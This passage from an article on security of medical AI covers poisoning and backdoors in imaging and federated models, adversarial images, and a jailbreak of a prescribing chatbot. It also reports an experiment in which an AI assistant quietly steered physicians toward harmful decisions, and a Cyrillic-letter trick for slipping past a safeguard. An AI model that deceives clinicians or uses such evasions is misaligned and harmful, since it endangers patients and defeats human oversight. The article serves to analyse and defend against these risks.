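Some hospitals may want to retrain an imaging model regularly on scans from their own archive. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026, describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million-image training set. In this scenario, the retrained model misses pneumonia in patients from one demographic group, and staff do not investigate because they take the errors for an ordinary disparity in care.

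The analysis concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, and that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. It included no new experiments or measurements, and based the sample sizes and success rates on 41 earlier studies. For imaging networks, those studies mostly used collections of everyday photographs, such as CIFAR and ImageNet, along with some medical images.

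The detection times are the authors' judgement, and they vary within the article, which also gives 6 to 24 months for a backdoored system that passes validation. An earlier version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), listed the detection times among the things its analysis "demonstrates". The published abstract more accurately calls them estimates. The article makes clear that none of its eight scenarios is based on a real attack.

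The finding about absolute numbers also may not apply to the pneumonia scenario. Souly and colleagues used triggers that clean text would not normally contain, but a million chest X-rays would include many from the targeted group, most of them correctly labeled. Those scans would weaken the effect of the 250 poisoned ones. An attacker could avoid this by using an artificial mark as the trigger, but would then also have to put the mark on each future victim's scan.

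The insider's job also affects what he can corrupt. If the hospital takes its labels from radiologists' reports, a technician who can alter images cannot choose the labels. He could, however, add a mark only to the scans of healthy patients, and the model would learn to associate the mark with health even though every label is correct. By the formula above, each of these scans would change the model only slightly, because *p* is already close to *y* when the lungs look normal. He would probably need many more scans than an attacker who could also change the labels.

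In another scenario, which requires no computer access, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software transcribes the visits into the health record, and the hospital later trains its models on them. The article estimates the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 and gives the scenario its lowest confidence rating. Hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for more than a year, and bribing one employee would be cheaper. But the scenario shows why checking for break-ins is not enough, since every record would come from a real appointment.

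### Updates from another hospital

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' data. A central server sends each hospital the current model. The hospital trains it on its own scans and returns the new weights, and the server combines them, usually as an average that gives more influence to hospitals with more data:

*θ* = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) *θₖ*

Here *θₖ* is the set of weights from hospital *k*, *nₖ* is its number of scans and *n* is the total. The server then sends *θ* out for another round.

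Federated learning protects privacy but makes poisoning harder to trace, because nobody outside a hospital may inspect its scans. If 50 hospitals each hold 20,000 scans and one poisons 250 of its own, the poisoned scans make up 1.25% of that hospital's data and 0.025% of the total. A malicious hospital can also falsify the weights it returns. With five hospitals of equal size, it could multiply its change by five to cancel out the averaging, unless the server rejects unusually large updates.

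In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) at Florida Atlantic University mostly studied images altered at the time of use, but in one experiment they poisoned the training to test a backdoor in a federated model. They simulated five hospitals that shared a vision-language model and trained only its final, classifying part. The images showed organs on CT, bowel tissue and kidney cells.

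The team compared four ways of combining the hospitals' models. FedAvg takes a plain weighted average. FedProx discourages each hospital's model from straying far from the shared one. FedBN lets hospitals keep some settings that adjust for differences in their images, and FedPer lets them keep their own version of the part of the model that classifies images. The table gives accuracy on normal images before and after the mildest version of the attack. The figures in brackets are the attack's success rate on images with the trigger.

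| Method | Organs | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 33.2% (70.8%) | 84.7% → 18.7% (99.9%) | 59.0% → 32.1% (100%) |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 61.3% (50.2%) | 75.5% → 76.0% (50.7%) | 46.0% → 45.0% (99.8%) |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 44.7% (49.9%) | 72.9% → 39.5% (49.1%) | 41.7% → 41.2% (99.6%) |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 40.6% (0%) | 75.8% → 82.2% (9.4%) | 46.0% → 32.1% (100%) |

FedAvg's results mostly show general damage. A hospital would quickly notice that its organ classifier's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 33%. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both ended up with 32.07% accuracy and a 100% success rate. That would happen if both models had begun to give one answer for every image, in which case the trigger made no difference.

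The attack on FedProx with bowel tissue images was much more like a true backdoor. Accuracy did not fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack, yet the trigger worked about half the time. On kidney cells, FedProx and FedBN lost at most one percentage point of accuracy while the trigger worked almost every time. But no hospital would have used those models, because even before the attack they were wrong on more than half of images without the trigger.

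## From a wrong output to a harmed patient

A wrong output harms a patient only if clinicians see it, believe it and act on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Suppose a misleading letter has led the treatment model to recommend a drug that the 66-year-old woman's kidneys cannot tolerate. Her oncologist might not open the program that day, or might reject the recommendation after seeing her kidney tests. She receives the drug only if the oncologist orders it and a pharmacist dispenses it. Even then, a blood test after the first dose might show that her kidneys are getting worse, and the oncologist would stop the drug.

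A missed finding goes through fewer checks. If an imaging model fails to mark a nodule and the radiologist concludes that the lungs are clear, nobody writes an order, so there is no pharmacist's review or abnormal blood test to reveal the mistake.

### Counting the errors that reach patients

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a treatment model for 100,000 recommendations a year, and attackers manipulate the input for 10 of them. Suppose also that 94% of the manipulations succeed, roughly the rate at which hidden text changed the advice of small commercial models in a laboratory, and that clinicians catch 70% of wrong recommendations. The number that reach patients is then:

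10 × 0.94 × 0.30 ≈ 2.8

Ordinary mistakes add far more. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases without any interference, it makes about 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, and clinicians miss about 300 of them.

The result changes if the attacker corrupts something that every recommendation depends on, such as the model's weights or the guidelines it retrieves:

100,000 × 0.94 × 0.30 = 28,200

An attacker therefore gains little by perfecting a single message. Raising the success rate from 94% to 100% would only increase the 2.8 to 3, whereas access to a shared component multiplies it by 10,000.

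The example's biggest weakness is that it treats all errors as equally serious. Many ordinary errors are minor, such as recommending the second-best of two similar drugs, but an attacker can choose the patient and the drug. If one in 100 of the ordinary errors that get through does serious harm, and all of the manipulated recommendations do, each kind seriously harms about 3 patients a year, and the hundredfold difference between them disappears.

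It also assumes that nobody notices the corrupted component for a year, so 28,200 is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. If a pharmacist recognised the pattern after a week, about 540 wrong recommendations would have reached patients. An attack that changed every recommendation would probably be noticed even sooner. A careful attacker would change the advice on one drug, or plant a backdoor that needs a trigger, which would affect fewer patients but might go unnoticed for much longer.

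The 300 ordinary errors also don't measure how many errors the model adds, since doctors make mistakes without it. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians made fewer treatment errors with an AI tool than without one. The least supported assumption is that clinicians catch 70% of errors, whatever the cause. They may catch far fewer when the software gives a persuasive reason for its advice.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

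*Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a randomised experiment on what happens when an AI assistant is instructed to mislead doctors. In it, 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines made decisions about anonymised patients in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with brain injuries and similar emergencies. The same model assisted them throughout. It was instructed to follow expert consensus in one condition and to steer the physician quietly towards harmful choices in the other, and the physicians did not know about these instructions.

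| | AI following consensus | AI steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |
| Harmful decisions, among those targeted | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |

About a quarter of the decisions under the hostile AI were presumably neither harmful nor correct, since those two groups add up to 74%. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and only two physicians suspected that it was steering them.

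Using this 49% in the worked example, instead of the 30% of errors that clinicians let through, would raise the number of manipulated recommendations that reach patients from 2.8 to 4.6, and from 28,200 to about 46,000 for the corrupted shared component. The experiment is closer to the shared-component case, because the experimenters controlled the assistant's standing instructions. An outsider who can only slip a sentence into one referral letter has less control over the conversation.

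Yesil concludes that human oversight is a weaker safeguard than people thought. The figures support this for a doctor with only the assistant to consult. But the cases were simulated, and a real intensive care unit has nurses, pharmacists, colleagues and a patient whose condition changes. The sample covered eight disciplines, so many of the physicians were probably working outside their own specialty, where they would have more reason to defer to the assistant. Hudes also notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

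The comparison with a helpful AI overstates the harm done by a wrong one. Some of the 83% correct decisions may have been correct only because the AI helped, so an unaided physician might have scored lower. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a design that avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assign each simulated case to be handled with or without an AI assistant, and count how often the physician submits the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Physicians working alone sometimes make that mistake too, so only the additional cases among physicians using the AI count as automation bias.

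Physicians trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the wrong advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

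Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

A radiology department that installs imaging software also chooses whether radiologists read a scan before or after they see the software's output. Radiologists in the GEMINI study read first, but software more often shows its marks from the start, and a model that drafts reports gives radiologists a full conclusion before they read the scan. If Columbia's finding carries over from text to images, showing the output first saves time but makes the model's errors harder to catch. Reading first does not protect against a well-forged scan, however.

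### Utah removes a step

In all of these experiments, a doctor made the final decision. Utah is testing whether software can make it for some prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which announced the pilot on 6 January, describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Utah's partner, Doctronic, is a New York company that runs an online clinic in all 50 states and employs its own physicians.

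The renewal starts on a dedicated Doctronic website, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The patient proves his identity, and a chatbot asks about his medicines and medical history. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch.

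About 190 drugs are eligible, though accounts differ slightly on the number. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. The list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics, drugs that require routine laboratory tests, and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

Physician review is supposed to shrink as the pilot goes on. In the first phase, a licensed physician has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave a more specific rule at the launch: physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions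 in each drug class, and the AI would then handle that class alone.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either party can end it at any time. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with an AI, send the state monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, and report any complaint or bad outcome it learns of.

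The main published evidence at the start came from Doctronic itself, which told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while renewing a prescription depends on noticing when an old treatment no longer suits the patient. An AI that is excellent at recognising sinus infections could still overlook a slow decline in kidney function.

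### The red-team test

In March 2026, Mindgard, a British firm that sells AI security tools, published the results of a red-team test, in which testers play the attacker. Its researchers manipulated a Doctronic chatbot in conversation until it accepted false medical guidance and gave dangerous advice, including unsafe doses. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that the researchers used relatively simple techniques and tested Doctronic's public chatbot rather than the Utah system.

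Matt Pavelle, co-chief executive of Doctronic, did not dispute that the chatbot could produce unsafe text, but replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription". He said that in Utah the software looks up the drug in the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has prescribed, checks the dose against outside databases, and sends the case to a physician if it detects unusual behaviour. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

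The test showed that a medical chatbot open to the public would repeat false guidance as advice, which could hurt someone who followed it at home. Mindgard did not test the Utah system, so the test did not show that this system would renew a prescription it should refuse. Pavelle's argument is convincing for the choice of drug and dose. If the software works as the company describes, ordinary code takes both from a pharmacy record and rejects everything outside a fixed list, so a conversation cannot change a prescription for a cholesterol tablet into one for an opioid.

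His argument is weaker for deciding whether to renew a drug on the list. That decision depends partly on the patient's answers, and a patient who wants a blood thinner could deny that he has been bleeding without needing a jailbreak. Axios also noted that a malicious user could influence the medical summary of the conversation. A physician who reviews a renewal using information the AI gathered might then approve it in good faith. But a patient who manipulated his own conversation would mostly endanger himself, and Pavelle said the test had not changed the chatbot for anyone else. Mindgard's test therefore corresponds to one of the 10 manipulated recommendations in the worked example, not to the corrupted shared component.

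The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office accepts that the test found potential vulnerabilities, but says the pilot's safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely. That may well be true, but a red team deliberately uses a system in ways that typical users don't.

The exchange before publication is less reassuring. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and two days later the company closed the ticket again. An error can be reversed only if someone reads the warning, and these first warnings apparently got no further than the support team.

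### The doctors' objections

Utah's physicians raised a different objection, which applies even if nobody attacks the system. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. According to ABC News, the five people who oversaw the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor.

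Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford added that doctors use an expiring prescription as an occasion to see the patient and check on other problems. Even if renewing the drug is correct, the patient could therefore miss a check-up. She also found no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own results. The state has since changed its position on both.

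KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to end the pilot. The state gave a longer answer on 6 May in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which discusses whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing any prescription.

The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In the memorandum, the Office concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It also concedes that the comparison with emergency departments, which often prescribe without a full record, is limited because doctors there can examine the patient.

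Even so, the Office decided not to make the record compulsory. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring the record might shut out the people who would gain most from the pilot. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they refuse.

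Three of the Office's arguments are weak. It says that a full record would add little because the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which it would matter most, but later in the same document it asks for blood tests before renewing several drugs that were still on the list. It also relies on the physician who reviews every renewal, although the later phases are meant to remove most of that review. Finally, the 125,000 deaths do not measure the pilot's benefit. Many people stop taking a drug because they cannot afford it or dislike its effects, and a faster renewal would not help them.

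The memorandum's detailed proposals take the doctors' objections more seriously than its main recommendation does:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and other drugs of that kind.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting, the chatbot should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the patient to a physician. These patients should also see a physician after about 90 days and have a review twice a year.
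- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients who take prednisone long-term should see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a drug that makes the body pass more water, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

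### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Out of 1,000 requests, the reviews would break down roughly like this:

| | AI recommended renewal (720) | AI referred to a physician (280) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 655 (91%) | 193 (69%) |
| Physician disagreed | 65 wanted more information | 87 thought the AI too cautious |

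When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually saw no need for more. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement from 91% to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved again. IBM's researchers had produced their 93% agreement between Watson and the Manipal tumour board in much the same way.

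The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could notice a missing blood test but not a fainting spell the patient had forgotten to mention. The sample was also small, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and agreement between a physician and an AI does not show what happened to the patient afterwards.

After about three months, the state's web page reported no serious safety incidents. A physician was checking every renewal, so this is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of renewals. By a common rule of thumb, if a system completes *n* renewals without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 such renewals, that limit is 1%, or 1,000 incidents in 100,000 renewals.

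The results give a rough idea of what the second phase would change. If physicians would still question 3% of the AI's renewals after two reviews, that would be 30 cases in every 1,000. A 10% sample would include about 3 of them, and the other 27 would go ahead unreviewed. A questioned renewal isn't necessarily harmful, so most of the 27 patients might be fine.

Doctronic may also make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. As with the threshold for flagging a mammogram, reducing unnecessary referrals will probably mean approving more renewals that a physician should have stopped. But the Office called overcaution appropriate for a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

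In August 2026, seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in its first phase. The Office had started an independent review and set up a working group with the licensing board. In October it announced three more pilots, including another renewal service, run by a company called August AI. It starts with about 148 drugs, and the state promises clearer liability, better access to health records and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These were among the critics' main demands. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians will again approve each refill at first and later review refills only afterwards, so a patient may already have taken the drug before the review.

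### What the records can show

In January 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI named medical chatbots the most significant health technology hazard of the year, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The ranking reflects ECRI's judgement of the danger rather than a count of injured patients.

For medical devices in the United States, the usual source for such a count is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It is badly suited to errors in a model's output. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped working, but a missed cancer may not be discovered until two years later. To report the error, someone would then have to recheck the old scan, find that the software had scored it low, and decide that this had contributed to the radiologist's mistake. Even complete reports would not give an error rate, because the database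 does not record how often hospitals used each device without trouble.

Harm from a system like Doctronic's might never appear there. The company regards its AI as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and its executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes to the state, but only those it learns of. A patient who bleeds after Doctronic renews a drug will go to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell the company.

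Almost all evidence of deliberate attacks on medical AI comes from researchers' experiments and invented scenarios. Mindgard's testers went further and manipulated a chatbot that patients were already using, but neither Axios nor MedCity News mentions a patient who received a wrong drug as a result.

Successful attacks would be hard to detect. In the worked example, about 3 manipulated recommendations reach patients each year alongside 300 ordinary errors, so an investigator who attributed any one of them to an honest mistake would be right 99% of the time. To identify the manipulated ones, she would need the exact text given to the model, including any hidden text, and a hospital that keeps only the model's answer cannot provide it.

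## Defences and how to test them

Investigators can rarely identify a manipulated recommendation afterwards, so hospitals and developers have to prevent manipulation or limit its damage. Developers can make the model harder to fool. Hospitals can protect the scans and documents the model receives, restrict how its output is used and monitor its results. Each defence works against only some attacks.

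### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes attacks part of a model's training. At each step, a program alters the training image to make the model's error as large as a limit allows, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Developers are looking for weights *θ* that solve:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

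The outer minimum is ordinary training, and the inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change *δ* to an image *x* with correct answer *y*. Developers usually approximate this maximum with PGD, the attack that takes many small steps.

The resulting model resists small changes like those it was trained on, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose some pixels are on average 0.005 brighter in scans with cancer. An ordinary model would use this difference to help detect cancer. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.01 can more than reverse the difference, so a model trained against that attacker learns to ignore those pixels and loses information that would help it classify unaltered scans.

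Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, published that December, applied adversarial training to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. They used 88,995 questions about eight types of medical image, about 80% for training and the rest for testing. One version of the model answered directly. The other wrote out its reasoning first and had a second stage of training to improve that reasoning. These are the shares of questions each version answered correctly:

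| Version of the model | Ordinary images | Images altered with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answer | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| SafeMed-R1, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

With the defence, the model gave about 270 fewer correct answers per 10,000 ordinary images. By these figures, the defence would increase the total number of correct answers only if attackers altered more than about 4.5% of all images, a higher share than any hospital is likely to face. The argument for adversarial training is therefore that attackers choose the images where an error does the most harm.

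The attack may also have been fairly weak. During training it took five steps of 0.002, up to a limit of 0.01, and the team used it on half the batches. The limit applied to the model's input embeddings, the numbers into which it converts an image, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of grey levels. The paper gives no separate limit for the test. Even the undefended models answered a quarter of the questions correctly, whereas the attacks on the 2018 classifiers left no correct answers. A stronger attack might have lowered SafeMed-R1's scores too.

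Pramana and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning makes a model more robust, because the version with reasoning did two percentage points better under attack. But that version had also received more adversarial training. Among the models with ordinary fine-tuning, the one with reasoning did slightly worse.

Adversarial training also takes longer, because the program has to compute each attack before training on it. SafeMed-R1's training schedule grew from 144 to 192 hours for each type of image, on 16 high-end processors. The team tested only PGD attacks on the image, so the results don't show whether the model resists false text, a forged tumour or an attack designed around its reasoning.

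### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every change below a certain size, including changes nobody has thought of. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the more common one with probability *p*, no change shorter than *R* can alter the result:

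*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original scan, and an attacker who alters the scan shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the two answers. If 99% of the copies are on the "cancer" side of that boundary, the centre of the cloud is 2.33*σ* from it. A shorter shift leaves more than half of the copies on the same side, so the majority answer remains "cancer".

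With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. The earlier attack on the linear model changed each pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 0.01. That change has a length of 0.01 × √50,176, or 2.24, so the certificate does not cover it. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of at most 0.0026 per pixel, which is less than one grey level. It also does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which has a length of 1.

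More noise would increase *R*, but the model still has to classify the noisy copies. For *R* to reach 2.24 with *p* = 0.99, *σ* would have to be about 0.96, nearly the whole range from black to white. That much noise would hide most findings.

The software also has to estimate *p* by running the model repeatedly. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 requires 299 noisy copies that all produce the same answer, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A hospital would therefore have to run the model about 300 times for each scan. Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in their design but report no certified results, and they acknowledge that it still requires a lot of computation for large vision-language models.

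Even a large *R* guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the model misses a tumour in 99% of the noisy copies, the software still certifies its wrong answer.

### Detecting altered images

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a second model to reject altered images. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five such detectors on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They trained the detectors on both ordinary images and images altered to fool a cancer classifier.

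When PGD changed each pixel by up to 0.004, about one grey level, the best detector distinguished altered images from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI. The weakest detector was 67% accurate on mammograms, where guessing would be about 50% accurate. Smaller changes were harder to detect, but they also affected the classifier less. Training a detector on very small changes helped only until the altered and ordinary images became too similar for it to learn the difference.

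The attacker in this study had full access to the cancer classifier, but the attacks took no account of the detector. A detector is itself a neural network or a similar model, so an attacker who has a copy could try to fool both at once by maximising:

*L*(classifier) + *λL*(detector)

The second term is the detector's error, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The published accuracies therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or ignores it. Joel and colleagues describe an arms race between defences and attacks that circumvent them.

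They also compared a detector with adversarial training. The test set contained ordinary and altered images, and the table gives the share the cancer classifier got right:

| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The detector's accuracy figures exclude the altered images it caught. On CT, it only restored the classifier's normal accuracy (75.6% against 75.4%), and somebody still has to read the scans it rejected. Adding the detector to adversarial training made the MRI result worse, probably because the detector also rejected genuine scans and the team counted those rejections as errors. In a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, a detector that wrongly rejected 1% of genuine scans would delay about 1,000 patients.

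These detectors learned to recognise the traces of small changes spread across an image. The study did not test whether they would detect a tumour that a GAN had added or removed.

### Signing and encrypting scans

A digital signature can detect a forged tumour and invisible noise equally well, because checking it does not involve interpreting the image. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file, which would change if even one pixel did, and encrypts it with a secret key. The radiologist's software recomputes the fingerprint and uses the scanner's public key to check that the two match.

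*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* says that DICOM has supported signatures since 2001 and that the file's header holds both the signature and a certificate identifying the signer. But Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use these signatures. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, a specialist blames manufacturers for not building most of the standard's security features into their products. He wants scanners to sign every image and the receiving software to check the signatures routinely and warn if one is missing.

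That warning is essential. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it, and if most scans in the archive have never had one, nobody will find its absence suspicious. Signatures have other gaps:

- A signature covers only the parts of the file that the signer listed. If the list leaves out the patient's name, an attacker can still attach the scan to somebody else.
- It proves nothing about what happened before signing. A patch in front of the camera or malicious software in the scanner would produce a validly signed image.
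- Harmless processing can break it. Splitting compressed image data into different pieces may be enough to invalidate a signature.
- Signatures remain trustworthy for only a few years, because computers get faster and certificates expire, while hospitals may need to keep scans for much longer.

Some of the technology is also out of date. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues for the committee that maintains DICOM, proposes replacing SHA-1, a method of computing fingerprints that is still in use. Under the proposal, products could continue to check old signatures.

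The current standard, DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), offers manufacturers two levels of support. At the basic level, a system must protect stored images from tampering and check signatures "wherever possible". At the stricter level, an archive must also pass on every value exactly as it received it, which keeps signatures valid but prevents the archive from fixing incomplete headers.

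Encrypting scans in transit would have stopped Mirsky's team from reading and altering the ones they intercepted, but it does not protect archived files from someone with a valid password. Hospitals also have to issue and check certificates for every scanner, workstation and server, because the DICOM standard leaves that to them.

In late 2025, Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Only five used the network port reserved for encrypted connections, though some of the others may encrypt traffic on other ports. More than 99% accepted connections that addressed them by a generic default name. Huq and Alves work for a security company that sells protection against such problems. Hospitals that leave a server open to the internet are also likely to be careless in other ways, so the figures are weak evidence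 about well-run hospitals.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) endorsed a 2025 white paper by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it recommends encryption, backups, firewalls, prompt security updates and limiting each device to a list of approved programs. It also asks departments to set up response teams and rehearse for an attack.

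These measures suit the attacks hospitals actually suffer. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. The measures would also make it harder for a forger to reach a scan, but they would do little to reveal a forgery afterwards unless someone compared the scan with a backup made before the forgery.

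### Separating instructions from data

Signing letters is not enough to protect a hospital's treatment model, because a letter from a real clinic may still contain hidden or false text. Marking where a document begins and ends does not reliably stop the model from following instructions inside it.

Goh and colleagues propose a layered design that does not rely on the model to resist attacks. Software first checks who the user is and screens the input for known attacks. After the model answers, a second check blocks any action outside the model's permitted scope, such as placing an order when it is meant only to write summaries. A clinician must then approve anything with serious consequences.

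Screening is the weakest of these layers because attackers can reword their text. Goh and colleagues describe how a question about a lethal dose of aspirin may get past a safeguard if a few letters are replaced with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Restricting the model's permissions is more reliable, since a model without permission to place orders cannot place one, however persuasive the letter is. It is also less convenient, because clinicians have to do the steps the software is not allowed to do. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment has measured how many attacks the layers would stop together.

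A stricter version would keep the letter away from the treatment model. A separate program would read the letter and fill in a form for the model with fixed fields, such as a number for kidney function and drug names from a list. Ordinary code would reject any other entry. A hidden instruction to recommend nifedipine would not fit in a number field. This would restore the protection that Watson had because staff typed in its input, but it would lose details that have no field, such as a patient's fear of surgery. A false kidney result would still get through because it is a valid entry.

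### Fixed limits on drugs and doses

Ordinary software can use fixed rules to check whether the drug in the model's output is on an approved list, whether the dose is below a maximum, and whether the drug is safe with the patient's other drugs. Utah's list of renewable drugs is one such limit. The check gives the same result for the same output, whether it came from an ordinary error, a poisoned letter or a backdoor in the model.

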